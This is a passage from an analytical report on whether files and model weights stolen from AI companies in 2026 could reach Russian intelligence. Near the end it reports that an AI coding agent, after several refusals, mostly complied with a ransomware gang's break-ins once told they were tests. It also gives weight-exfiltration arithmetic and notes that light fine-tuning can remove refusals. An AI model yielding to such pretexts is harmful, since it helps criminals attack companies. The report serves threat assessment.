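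The affected repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. Operating systems check these signatures to confirm that a program comes from the company named on it. A thief with the certificates might be able to make a malicious program look like the genuine ChatGPT app, which would be useful to a ransomware gang and even more useful to a spy targeting a particular user.

OpenAI replaced the certificates for its Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps, and told Mac users to update by 12 June. It worked with partners to block new approvals under the old Mac certificate, so that by default a Mac would refuse to run a fake app signed with it. It did not cancel the old certificate at once, because that might have stopped people from installing or opening genuine apps. OpenAI found no malware signed in its name.

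In its statement, OpenAI did not say outright whether the attackers copied the certificates. It described replacing them as a precaution, but also listed its signing keys as "impacted". Replacing them all was sensible either way, because an attacker could later misuse any key that might have leaked.

OpenAI was already introducing a defence that would have prevented the infection, but the two employees' devices did not yet have it. After an earlier incident involving another library, Axios, the company had begun setting its computers to refuse very recently published software packages. This works well against such attacks because maintainers often find and remove a malicious package within hours.

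OpenAI was the victim and has an interest in reassuring its customers, but its account is fairly specific and includes an admission it could have left out, that the intruders had reached its source code. The company also reported no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials to get back in. On this evidence, the criminals got into a leading AI company and stole useful credentials, but the company replaced them before anyone is known to have used them.

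### Mistral: poisoned packages and an offer of 450 repositories

The same campaign hit Mistral and used its software to attack others. Mistral (2026) reported that the worm led to the publication of poisoned versions of its software development kits, which customers use to connect their own programs to Mistral's models. The company's investigation found one affected developer device and no impact on its infrastructure.

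Mistral's JavaScript packages were harmless because the malicious code depended on a missing file. On Linux computers, however, the Python version started a hidden process that collected credentials. That version was available for about three hours on the night of 11 to 12 May. Mistral advised anyone who had installed it to replace every password and key that the computer could reach.

TeamPCP claimed to have taken much more and offered to sell about five gigabytes of data from some 450 internal Mistral repositories, according to Apostol's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach*. Mistral's advisory doesn't mention the offer. The company closed its investigation on 14 May, three days after the first poisoned packages appeared.

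The two accounts could both be true. A programmer's computer often holds copies of a company's code or can download them, so criminals could have taken repositories without breaking into the servers on which Mistral runs its models. TeamPCP also had a record of real break-ins, including one at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where many programmers store code. But its offer was an advertisement, so it had reason to make the goods sound valuable.

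If the offer was genuine, the 450 repositories averaged about 11 megabytes each, a plausible size for source code and documents. The total of five gigabytes is too small for the weights of a large model. Even a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up about 14 gigabytes in a common format.

Any buyer would therefore have got code, and perhaps passwords that programmers had left in it. It isn't publicly known whether anyone bought it. An intelligence service could have bought it through an intermediary, as it can with stolen logins.

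### Two men in Perth

On 26 August 2026 Australian police charged two men from Western Australia with a total of 14 offences over their alleged membership of TeamPCP. The police did not formally name them, but the Australian broadcaster ABC identified them as Ruben Thomson, 21, and Louis Gaebler, 23, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). Police allege that the men were "principal participants" and were paid in cryptocurrency, but no court has tried the case.

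An FBI official called Thomson the group's alleged leader at the press conference, which is transcribed in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). The Canadian security company Flare reached the same conclusion with high confidence. It connected an online alias associated with TeamPCP to an account in Thomson's name and to a web domain that had controlled the Mini Shai-Hulud worm. Mistral lists the same domain among the signs of infection, so Flare's research also links Thomson to the May attacks.

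Others doubt that the group has a single leader. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told Krebs that TeamPCP was a "peer community" of skilled individuals rather than a structured gang, though he thought it had a clear centre. Members of several criminal groups talked every day on one chat server. The FBI said it was investigating other suspects in several countries but did not name the countries. Nothing the police have published suggests that any of these suspects are in Russia, though some could be.

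Sophos believes that TeamPCP's members came from The Com, a loose international network of mainly English-speaking cybercriminals. Lapsus$ has similar roots. In 2023 a British jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's earlier attacks, though different people may now be using its name.

This case differs from those of Evil Corp and Conti because an alleged hacker in Perth can't rely on the FSB to protect him from the local police. The AFP's Graeme Marshall said that Australian police usually deal with hackers in countries where they can't make an arrest, and have to rely on measures such as sanctions. In this case they began investigating in April and had two suspects in court by the end of August.

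Police seized about 100 terabytes of data at one address and had not finished examining it. If the data includes Mercor's files, investigators may be able to establish what the thieves took and who bought it. This could take a long time, since one of the charges against Thomson is that he refused to hand over the passwords to his devices.

Seizing the disks does not recover copies that TeamPCP has already sold or shared, and it shared a lot. Dataminr's *Industrialized Ransomware Deployment* (2026) reports that by April the group was saying it wanted to focus on supplying other criminals with access to networks. After the worm's source code appeared online in May, the group offered a $1,000 prize for the largest attack using it and told contestants it would buy any valuable access they obtained. A later attack with the same worm may therefore be the work of people who have never met the suspects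 in Perth.

### Where are Vect's operators?

The main reason to look for a Russian connection is TeamPCP's partnership with Vect, a ransomware-as-a-service business. Vect announced in late March 2026 that the two groups would use credentials TeamPCP had stolen to attack the organisations affected by the Trivy and LiteLLM break-ins. In April, Vect gave a free affiliate account to every member of BreachForums, an English-language criminal forum with more than 300,000 users.

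Some of Vect's habits look Russian. It first advertised on 31 December 2025 on Rehub, a Russian-language criminal forum, offering free access to criminals in former Soviet countries (Harper, *Vect*, 2026). Everyone else had to pay $250. SOCRadar's *Dark Web Profile* (2026) lists these among the signs that point to a "Russian-speaking operational base". Dataminr, a little more cautiously, calls the free access consistent with one.

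Both companies refer to the Russian language, though, and Russian speakers live in many countries. The free offer covered Ukraine as well as Russia. Beazley Security suggests that Vect may have been trying to attract established criminals, since many of the most experienced ransomware affiliates speak Russian. A new group from any country might do the same.

The evidence from the software is mixed. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) found that two of the software's three versions check the computer's language and time zone and stop if these belong to a former Soviet country. Russian gangs traditionally used such checks to avoid trouble with the police at home. But Vect's list of protected countries includes Ukraine, which most ransomware businesses removed from their lists after the 2022 invasion. Check Point Research thinks Vect either used old code or had an AI model trained on older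 examples write the check.

The Windows version has no such check. A gang seriously worried about infecting Russian companies would want it there most, because Windows is so common in offices. The developers may have copied the check because ransomware is supposed to have one.

Another clue is the name of an older ransomware operation, Devman, which appears inside Vect's program. Devman's software descends from Conti and LockBit, among others, so a real connection would link Vect more closely to the Russian gangs. SOCRadar considers the name the strongest of Vect's links to other groups, but says it could be a false flag. JUMPSEC, a British security company, points out that anyone could have planted the name, and found no overlap in the two programs' code or how they work. It suspects that Vect may have borrowed the name to seem more established.

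Researchers also disagree about how experienced Vect's operators are. Dataminr inferred from the quality of their affiliate programme that they were veterans. Less than two weeks later, Check Point Research showed that the ransomware permanently destroys parts of every file larger than 128 kilobytes, so victims who pay can't fully recover their most important files. A gang with years of experience would probably have noticed this flaw, because victims have little reason to pay criminals who can't restore their files. The flaw therefore makes it less likely that Vect is an old Russian gang with a new name.

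Vect's operators probably include Russian speakers, but the public evidence doesn't show what country they live in, and none of it connects them to a Russian intelligence service. An arrest, a seized server or a traced payment would be better evidence of their location than the clues in their code, but SOCRadar knew of no police action against the group as of May 2026.

Whether Vect's operators are in Russia matters because credentials passed between the two groups. TeamPCP says it never used Vect's encryption software, but Sophos reports at least one confirmed Vect attack that used credentials from TeamPCP. If Vect's operators are in Russia, some of what the Australians allegedly helped steal has already reached people the FSB could question or arrest. Nobody has reported that this included credentials from an AI company.

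The partnership seems to have achieved less than it promised. In late April Vect's leak site listed only two victims, both from TeamPCP's attacks, although SOCRadar counted 25 Vect victims in total by early June. S2W's *Inside the Ecosystem & Operations* (2026) reports that the site had stopped operating by 24 June. In early July, *Warning Over “Industrialized” Cyber-Attacks by Ransomware Gang* (Palmer, 2026) still reported warnings from researchers and the FBI. Those warnings are reasonable because stolen credentials that nobody has replaced still work after a leak site closes.

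### The 2023 theft from OpenAI's internal forum

An earlier break-in at OpenAI shows how a company may decide that a theft does not concern the government. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times made the incident public in July 2024.

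OpenAI's executives had told the staff and the board about the incident in April 2023. They decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners. They also did not consider it a threat to national security, since they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The company did not inform the FBI.

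The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because even if the executives were right about the hacker, an individual can sell or give away what he has stolen. Alexsey Belan also began as a private criminal. A company can rarely find out by itself whether a hacker has dealings with anyone else, but OpenAI could have asked the FBI.

The public does not know what the hacker did with the information or which country he lived in. The discussions may have been of little use to an outsider, or they may have helped a competitor avoid some failed experiments. Among known break-ins at AI companies, this is the clearest case of an outsider obtaining information about how a leading developer's technology worked. Mercor's customers may have lost more information of this kind, but they have not confirmed it.

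### Context.ai and JADEPUFFER

Criminals can also use an AI company to reach its customers. In 2026 hackers broke into Vercel, an American company that hosts websites, and the attack reportedly began with an infostealer infection at Context.ai, a small AI company. If so, the hackers benefited from Context.ai's connection to another company's systems, and the value of its own technology hardly mattered.

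This is a particular problem for AI companies because their customers increasingly let AI products read email, documents and code. A start-up with a few dozen employees may have access to the files of much larger firms without having their security staff. An intelligence officer could value such a start-up more for access to its customers than for anything on its own servers.

JADEPUFFER poses a different threat because it encrypts AI models. The owner loses the use of an encrypted model, at least until it restores a backup, but the attacker does not necessarily have a copy to pass on to a government.

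Malware has to read a file before it can encrypt it, so an intruder who can encrypt a model's weights has already got past the controls meant to protect them. To steal the weights, he would still have to move a very large amount of data out of the network unnoticed. But a gang that came to see models as valuable might try to copy them before encrypting them.

### No known case of a gang in Russia

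There is no publicly documented case of a Russia-based gang breaking into a leading AI developer and taking its models, code or training data. Vect is the nearest candidate among the groups involved in the 2026 attacks, but neither its location nor any role in the thefts from Mercor, OpenAI or Mistral has been established. So many companies now call themselves AI businesses that a smaller one may well be on some Russian gang's leak site, but no well-documented example has become prominent.

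Russian gangs may have had less interest in these companies because the gangs' usual business depends on stopping a victim's work. They prefer targets such as factories and hospitals, which can't wait long to get their computers back. An AI developer keeps much of what it values in code repositories and cloud storage, and criminals need keys more than ransomware to get at it. TeamPCP specialised in stealing such keys.

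The public record probably also exaggerates the difference. TeamPCP and its associates taunted their victims on social media, sometimes before the press had reported the break-ins. A gang that wants to be paid quietly has no reason to do this, and the Conti chats showed that a victim that pays early may never appear on a leak site. Outsiders therefore might not know if a Russian gang had robbed an AI company and received a ransom.

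Gangs with Russian ties are capable of similar attacks. In 2023 the Russian-speaking gang Cl0p used a flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer program, to steal data from hundreds of organisations at once. Nolan said the LiteLLM attack could lead to a similar wave of extortion. DanaBot also reached programmers through poisoned packages in 2021.

A gang in Russia could also have bought what TeamPCP stole. TeamPCP offered Mistral's supposed repositories for sale to anyone, and Lapsus$ did the same with Mercor's data. No buyer is publicly known for either, so the Australian arrests provide a good deal of evidence about who broke in but very little about who has the files now.

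## What the Russian state could do with stolen AI data or access

If a Russian intelligence service has obtained any of the files stolen in 2026, their value depends on the type of file. An officer can read stolen conversations right away, but using model weights requires a rack of expensive chips, which Russia has trouble getting, and someone who knows how to run a model on them.

### Customer conversations

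Stolen chat logs would need the least preparation to use. FSB officers allegedly used the Yahoo hack to read the email of diplomats, journalists and officials, and the same kinds of people now ask chatbots for help with drafts, contracts and code. They also tell chatbots things they might not put in an email, such as a symptom or a worry about debts. An officer could use these details to recruit or blackmail them.

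Someone using stolen chats would first need to know who wrote them. If the company stores chats separately from users' names and email addresses, a thief who took only the chats would have to guess each user's identity from what they wrote.

An intelligence service can use a free AI model to sort a large archive of chats. In November 2026 Sber, a state-owned Russian bank and technology group, released GigaChat 4 and a smaller version with 37 billion parameters. The smaller version runs on a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, according to Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*. A service could run it in its own building, so nobody outside would see what the service was reading.

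Some of this material is useful only for a short time. A minister's draft speech, for example, has little value after the minister gives it, but a confession can embarrass its author for decades.

### Logins and network access

A stolen login or key can be used immediately but may soon stop working. OpenAI, for example, replaced the ones it lost in May 2026. A gang that negotiates a ransom for three weeks before approaching an intelligence officer may have no working access left to offer. The officer would gain much more if he heard of the break-in while it was still going on, or if the gang had left itself a second way in.

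With working access, an intelligence service could read the staff's messages, or use it to reach customers who have connected the company's products to their own files. It could also do damage, for instance by deleting data or inserting malicious code into software that customers install. A criminal gang would usually have little reason to attempt sabotage unless it could demand a ransom for undoing the damage or someone paid it to do the work.

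Anyone who holds a customer's key to an AI service can also send requests to the company's models in the customer's name and at the customer's expense. A Russian intelligence unit that could not open its own account could use a stolen key this way until the customer noticed the charges.

### The size of a stolen model

Developers often store each of a model's parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, in one byte. A model with a trillion parameters then takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about 2.2 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, or in 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. If he kept to 10 megabits per second to avoid attention, it would take a little over nine days. The hackers who breached Yahoo had access for far longer than that.

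A company can cap how much data may leave the servers that hold its model weights, which would slow a thief down. But the size of the weights file gives little protection by itself. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor.

To run the model, the thief has to load its weights into the memory of AI chips. A terabyte of weights requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the thief needs two servers. Their 16 chips hold 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves 280 for the working memory the model uses during a conversation.

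We can check this arithmetic against models that anyone can download. Sber's developers describe running the full GigaChat 4 on two servers with eight H100s each. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters and needs at least 16 similar chips, according to *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a user guide for vLLM, a free program that runs such models. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters but takes up only about 50% more memory, because Moonshot stored most of them in half a byte each. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), by the cloud company Hyperstack, describes running K3 on 32 of the H100s that the company rents out. Nvidia's rival AMD (2026) fitted it onto eight of its own newer chips, which have more memory.

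| Model | Parameters | Size of the weights | Time to copy at 1 gigabit per second | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 4 | 708 billion | About 0.7 terabytes | 1.6 hours | 16 H100s |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | About 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 16 H800s or H200s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 terabytes | 3.5 hours | 32 H100s, or 8 newer AMD chips |

Hyperstack charges $64 an hour for those chips, so a customer who kept the model running for a year would pay about $560,000. The hourly rate is a "spot" price, which is lower because the provider can take the machines back at short notice. A reliable service would cost more, but it would still be a small sum for a government.

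The leading American companies don't publish the size of their best models. If a model had five trillion parameters at a byte each, its weights would fill the memory of 63 chips and take 11 hours to copy at a gigabit per second. That size would be inconvenient for a thief, but a state could handle it.

Software could be a bigger obstacle. Hyperstack's copy of Kimi K3 was answering requests 11 minutes after the launch because a free program, SGLang, already supported the model. A stolen model would come without that support. Unless the thief also took the company's code for running it, engineers would have to work out the model's structure from its files. That might take capable people weeks, and they might fail.

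A team of hackers or analysts would need only one running copy of the model, far fewer than a public chatbot needs. Training the model further takes a lot of memory. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the extra numbers that training involves, which is 16 terabytes, or 200 chips, for a trillion parameters. Methods that adjust only a small number of the weights need less memory, and may be enough to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

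### How much computing power Russia has

Russia has enough chips to run a stolen model. *Supercomputers*, a page on the website of the Russian search company Yandex, lists 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each in the company's Chervonenkis machine. Together, the chips could hold 99 copies of a trillion-parameter model, though they would run them more slowly than the newer H100 would.

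Chervonenkis was the most powerful supercomputer that anyone in Russia had publicly disclosed, but it is tiny by world standards. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026), an article for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world's AI computing power is equivalent to about 20 million H100s. An A100 does roughly a third of the work of an H100, so Chervonenkis is equivalent to about 500 H100s, or one forty-thousandth of the total.

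Yandex's three supercomputers may not be working now. Ukrainian drones struck the company's data centres on several nights in October 2026 and put all three out of service, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Specialists quoted there believe that soot drawn in with the cooling air damaged the electronics, and that replacing ruined chips could take years. Much of this is inference from how the cooling works.

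The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) puts the Yandex and Sber sites that Ukraine struck at roughly 11% of Russia's data centre capacity. Most services were running again by mid-November, but full repairs could take up to six months.

Public rankings probably understate Russia's supercomputing capacity, because owners don't have to disclose their machines. The country's tenth-ranked machine, at HSE University in Moscow, has a peak of only 3.5 petaflops, compared with 21.5 for Chervonenkis.

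GigaChat 4 uses about 41 billion parameters at a time, and Sber planned to train it on about 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter in use for each token, or roughly 5 × 10²⁴ calculations in total. These would take Chervonenkis about nine months at 40% of its top speed, so Sber very likely owns or rents computing power on a similar scale.

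American sanctions have halted Russia's imports of the US-made chips used to train AI models, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). Russian companies have turned to "parallel imports", buying through other countries without the manufacturer's consent. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites figures from the company Kodik showing that deliveries of AI servers by this route fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026. The wait grew from two months to six.

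Official statistics can't be used to check these figures, because Russian customs records for 2025 contain no transactions for certain types of product, apparently including chips. The Insider suspects deliberate, large-scale falsification. If officials are hiding imports, more servers may be arriving than Kodik believes.

Each copy of a stolen model would need two servers, so an intelligence service with only tens of servers could easily run a few models, but it would have far too few servers to train a rival to the best American ones.

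Russia can't easily make up its shortage of AI chips from domestic or Chinese suppliers. In October 2026 a government working group proposed allowing foreign AI chips in state systems and critical infrastructure because there were no Russian ones, CNews reported. Sber makes do with stockpiled Western chips, Chinese alternatives and some domestic hardware, according to Tom's Hardware. Its chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May to ask for the country's most advanced chips, but a source told Reuters that the talks were inconclusive.

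A recent decree lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. Neighbouring Kazakhstan is an obvious candidate, since a company there has ordered up to 300 servers with Nvidia's latest chips. An intelligence service might hesitate to put stolen American weights on those servers, because Kazakhstan depends on good relations with the West to get such chips.

### Training data, methods and code

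Stolen training data and methods are mainly useful to organizations that build their own models. In Russia, the obvious candidates are Sber and Yandex.

Sber has shown that it can train a large model. Experts consulted by Vedomosti estimated that its GigaChat 4 cost 4–6 billion roubles (about $50–80 million) to develop. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, GigaChat 4 scored 71%, up from 30% for its predecessor. The Chinese model DeepSeek 4.1 scored 62% and France's Mistral 4 Large 78%. On HLE, a test of hard academic questions, GigaChat 4 scored only 24%, compared with DeepSeek's 43%.

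Sber compared GigaChat 4 with other models itself. Its press release, *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (ITWeb, 2026), places the model in a leading group with Chinese models and a French one, but does not compare it with any American model. GigaChat 4's clearest advantage is in Russian conversation, where Sber gave it 86 points and the nearest competitor 82.

Less is public about Yandex. IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* reports that Yandex has added a reasoning mode to its own GPT model, and that more Russian companies are adapting free foreign models instead of training their own.

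Of the two kinds of material, a Russian developer could use stolen training data sooner. Sber already has trillions of tokens of web text, but examples written by doctors, lawyers or mathematicians are scarce, and engineers could add a stolen collection of them to the next round of training within weeks. Sber might gain most on questions like those in HLE, where its GigaChat 4 model is weakest. Much of the stolen material would be in English, but the mathematics and code in it would still help a Russian model.

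Methods and code take more skill to use. The stolen Yahoo code let the hackers forge cookies for people's mailboxes, but a description of how to train a model is useful only after a team has adapted it to its own data and chips and tested the result. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, the economist Kiselev (2026) attributes Russia's growing technological lag partly to the emigration of huge numbers of specialists.

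Russia clearly still has some capable AI engineers. For GigaChat 4, Sber's engineers used a technique that DeepSeek had published and made freely available, which saves computing power on long texts by having the model attend only to the most relevant passages. A team that can do this could probably also use a stolen method.

Stolen methods could help Russian developers skip experiments that would fail, which is especially valuable because they have few chips. But some methods pay off only on computing clusters larger than any in Russia.

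The stolen material would also have to get from an intelligence officer to engineers at a developer such as Sber. The officer would need to recognise what he had, and the developer would need to accept it. The intelligence service's own hackers might find the code more useful than Sber would, because they could search it for passwords and security flaws.

The state's own AI work may need stolen models less than Sber does. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* (2025) describes a programme that puts military uses first, such as guiding attack drones by camera when jamming cuts off their signals. The computer in a single-use drone has to be small and cheap, so it can't run a model that fills 16 data-centre chips, although engineers could use such a model to write the drone's software.

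### Why steal what is free?

Free models can already do much of what a stolen model could do for Russia. Since July 2026, anyone has been able to download the weights of Kimi K3, a capable model. A Russian intelligence service can run it on its own servers, where no foreign company monitors its use, and retrain it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The service doesn't need a criminal gang's help to do this, and there is no theft to discover.

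Russian-speaking criminals don't seem to need stolen weights either. Meduza (2026), citing Reuters, reported that a new ransomware group called Aur0ra used the AI agent in Cursor, a commercial coding program, against seven companies between 8 April and 21 May 2026. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and carried out hundreds of malicious operations, including stealing logins. It refused several times, but the hackers almost always got it to comply by telling it that the break-in was part of a test.

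Gambit Security, the company that found the chat logs, thinks the agent probably let the group finish its break-ins 30 to 50% faster. Reuters could not establish how much the agent had helped. The victims included a maker of cleaning products and a firm that certifies helicopter landing pads, so the case doesn't show that the agent could get a gang into a well-defended AI company. There is also no public evidence that Aur0ra works for the Russian state, or even that its members live in Russia.

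The main counterargument is that AI companies keep their strongest models to themselves, at least for a while. People who use a commercial model have to work around its refusals, and the company can read suspicious requests and close their accounts. They can avoid this supervision by running a free model, but it will be weaker. With the stolen weights of an unreleased model, they could use a stronger model without supervision.

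Aur0ra supports this argument less than it might seem to, because the hackers exposed themselves by leaving one of their own servers unsecured, and nothing in Meduza's account suggests that either company's monitoring caught them. Still, a gang can accept the risk of losing an account, while an intelligence service would be more worried about showing an American company which ministry it was trying to break into.

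The stronger model would add little for tasks that a free model can already do, such as writing a convincing phishing email or summarising a mailbox. It would be more useful for harder tasks such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software, where the best model might succeed when others fail. An intelligence service could then produce some of the exploits it now has to buy from brokers like Operation Zero. This advantage would shrink as free models improved, so the service would have to use the weights quickly.

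Russia also has an economic reason to steal weights. Training a leading model takes far more chips than Russia can import, but running a copy takes only a few servers. A thief gets the benefit of all the computing power the developer used for training, which is most useful to a country that can't buy that power.

Sber would find it hard to profit openly from a stolen model. It published the weights of GigaChat 4, and if it released a stolen model under its own name in the same way, the owner could compare the files. An intelligence service that kept its copy secret would not run this risk.

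Official statements give some hints of what Russia wants. At Sber's AI conference in November 2026, Vladimir Putin named electricity, power grids and complex components as the bottlenecks in the technology race, none of which can be stolen from an AI company's servers. In 2025, the Dutch intelligence services described Laundry Bear's interest in advanced technology but did not single out AI companies. The US Treasury said more specifically in February 2026 that Operation Zero had sought the data that people upload to AI applications.

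## How the cases compare, and how likely the whole path is

An AI company's files could reach the Russian state through criminals in five steps: the criminals break in (1) and take something valuable (2), and the state learns of it (3), obtains it (4) and can use it (5). The table uses these numbers to compare how far the known cases got.

| Case | Who started it | What the state gave | What the state received | Steps shown | Evidence |
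|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | Unclear: the FSB or a hacker it was sheltering | Safety, and information about police methods | Mailboxes, user records and login code | All five, as allegations | Detailed indictment, and a guilty plea from a man who took no part in the break-in |
| Evil Corp | Russian services, according to two governments | Contacts before 2019; a former FSB officer arranged protection afterwards | Unknown | 1 and 2 for ordinary crime; tasking alleged | Sanctions notices and a police paper, with no details of the tasks |
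| Conti and Bellingcat | Probably the hackers, possibly the FSB | Perhaps safety | Unknown | 1, and probably 2 | Leaked chats and an anonymous tip |
| Conti and Academi | Probably someone outside the gang | Perhaps safety | Possibly the stolen files | 1 and 2; perhaps 3 and 4 | Leaked chats and vendor assessments |
| GameOver Zeus | Bogachev, or officers using his botnet | Protection | Unknown | 1, and searches for secrets | Search terms from the control servers |
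| DanaBot | Unknown users of its espionage version | No known arrests | Diplomats' data, if those users worked for Russia | 1 and 2 | Indictment and seized servers; the Russian role is inferred |
| Void Blizzard | The state, allegedly through a contractor | Presumably money | Email and files | 1 to 4 alleged, and preparation for 5 | Indictment, Dutch intelligence and Microsoft |
| Operation Zero | Peter Williams, an insider | Nothing known; the broker paid him | Probably some of the hacking tools | 2 proved; 3 and 4 inferred | Guilty plea for the sale, official statement for the resale |
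| AI companies in 2026 | Criminals, two of them allegedly Australians | Nothing known | Nothing known | 1 and 2 | Company statements, criminals' claims and untested charges |

The REvil and Cryptex cases are missing because they concern whom Russia arrests. Neither involves stolen data that might have reached the state.

### What the cases have in common

The evidence gets weaker the closer it gets to the Russian state. Karim Baratov and Peter Williams both pleaded guilty, but Baratov didn't know that his customer was an FSB officer, and Williams dealt with a broker. Denis Obrezko, the former FSB officer accused in the Void Blizzard case, could probably tell an American court much more. He has denied the charges so far, and his lawyer plans to contest them "on both factual and legal grounds", according to GDN Online's *Russian man refutes US cyber spying accusation*.

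In most of these cases, the target was other people's correspondence and documents. The Yahoo officers read mailboxes, the DanaBot spies collected diplomats' letters, and Void Blizzard copied email in bulk. Operation Zero instead bought technology for breaking into phones and computers. Judging by these cases, a Russian intelligence officer who heard about a break-in at an AI company would probably ask for the customers' conversations before asking for the model.

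The state also seems to pay very little. It mostly gave the criminals favors that cost it nothing, such as leaving them alone or warning them about an investigation. The known payments were small by the standards of espionage, ranging from about $100 for a mailbox to $1.3 million, which a broker paid for at least eight hacking tools. If asking for files costs an officer almost nothing, he has little reason to ask only for the ones he is sure he needs.

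Sometimes the state's help extends abroad. The Record reported that after Thai police arrested Obrezko, Russian diplomats visited him in detention and tried to have him returned to Russia, and Moscow put him on an international wanted list. These efforts may mean he was valuable to someone in Moscow, but Russia also tries to bring home citizens with no known connection to intelligence.

### Three routes to the state

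Stolen material can reach a Russian service in three ways. An officer can task a criminal with stealing it, a criminal can offer what he already has, or the service can buy or reuse a criminal's access and steal the material itself.

Governments pay the most attention to tasking, but the published evidence for it is weaker than their statements suggest. Recorded Future's 2025 study describes "direct, tasking-level coordination" between criminal leaders and Russian intelligence intermediaries in its key findings, but later calls the evidence that Conti received tasks "anecdotal" and leaves open whether anyone ordered the Academi break-in. The Yahoo indictment is still the best account of officers directing criminals, though it is clearer about which mailboxes the officers chose than about who first decided to attack the company.

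The second route, in which a criminal makes the offer, is the hardest to observe. Conti's managers discussed whether the gang wanted the Bellingcat material, and Williams took his stolen tools to a broker. But there is no well-documented case of a Russian gang that broke into a company purely for money and then handed the files to an intelligence officer. Such a handover would leave almost no trace outside Russia. The victim would see an ordinary ransomware attack, and the gang would have no reason to tell the victim that it had shared the files.

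Buying or reusing access is better documented, because the state's own hackers then have to enter the victim's network, where investigators can find them. Void Blizzard probably bought stolen cookies, and Secret Blizzard used a criminal botnet. Google reports that the GRU's Sandworm unit has also used criminal capabilities in the war against Ukraine. Files on a leak site are even easier to obtain, and in its latest annual comparison Google counted almost 50% more leak sites than a year earlier.

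Official statements often don't distinguish between the three routes. In July 2026 the EU and Britain imposed sanctions on Russian officers, criminals and companies at the same time. The EU's diplomatic service said that the criminals and companies in this network acted under Russia's "instruction, direction or control, or in support of its strategic objectives" (EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026)). The second half of that phrase could cover a gang that has never spoken to an officer. Britain referred to criminals in "proxy networks linked to the Russian Intelligence Services", as quoted in Reuters' *UK targets Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (2026). Both descriptions may be enough to justify freezing someone's assets, but an AI company can't use them to determine whether a criminal who stole from it takes orders from the Russian state.

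### A rough estimate

Nobody has data on how often stolen files complete the whole path, so any probability is based on guesses. Writing the guesses down at least shows which ones the result depends on. Every number in the next table, including the ranges, is an assumption.

The estimate covers break-ins that no officer ordered, at all the leading AI developers together, over one year. Each number is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. "Lesser data" means customer conversations, internal documents, code and logins.

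| Step | Weights (assumed) | Lesser data (assumed) | Range for weights (assumed) | Result for weights across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Criminals break in | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2% to 0.9% |
| 2. They take the material | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.05% to 1.6% |
| 3. The state learns of it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.7 | 0.09% to 1.2% |
| 4. The state obtains it | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.95 | 0.2% to 0.7% |
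| 5. The state can use it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2% to 0.9% |

For weights, 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 gives about 0.5% a year. For lesser data, 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 gives about 5%. If nothing changed for five years, the chance of at least one such loss would be roughly 2.6% for weights and 23% for lesser data.

The first number, 0.5, has some support. Outsiders are known to have broken into OpenAI in two of the past four years, 2023 and 2026, and other break-ins probably stayed secret, so the number is, if anything, too low. The calculation also counts only one break-in a year, though criminals reached both OpenAI and Mistral in May 2026.

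The number for the second step is much lower for weights because developers guard them better than email, and because a gang may not look for them. The third number is an average over very different thieves. A gang that already pays an FSB officer might tell him within days, while two young men in Perth might never meet anyone who knows one. The fourth number is fairly high because a hacker in Russia has little reason to refuse if an officer asks for a copy. But he may already have been arrested abroad, or have sold the files and deleted his own copy. The fifth number is lower for weights because they are harder to use than conversations.

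For weights, the second assumption, the chance that a gang inside the network manages to steal them, matters most. It could plausibly be ten times lower than assumed or three times higher. Halving any of the five numbers would halve the result, but most of them can't be wrong by much. The first, for example, can at most double, because a probability can't exceed 1.

The known break-ins do little to narrow the estimate of how likely a break-in is to lead to a theft of weights. None of the three at OpenAI and Mistral is known to have led to one. If the true chance were 0.1, three break-ins would all end without a theft about 73% of the time, and if it were 0.3, about a third of the time.

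For lesser data, the third assumption matters most. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.7 increases the result from 0.8% to about 12%. The cases also provide the least evidence about this assumption, because outsiders can't see whether a gang tells an officer about a break-in. For the second step, a company can at least search its logs to find out what left the network.

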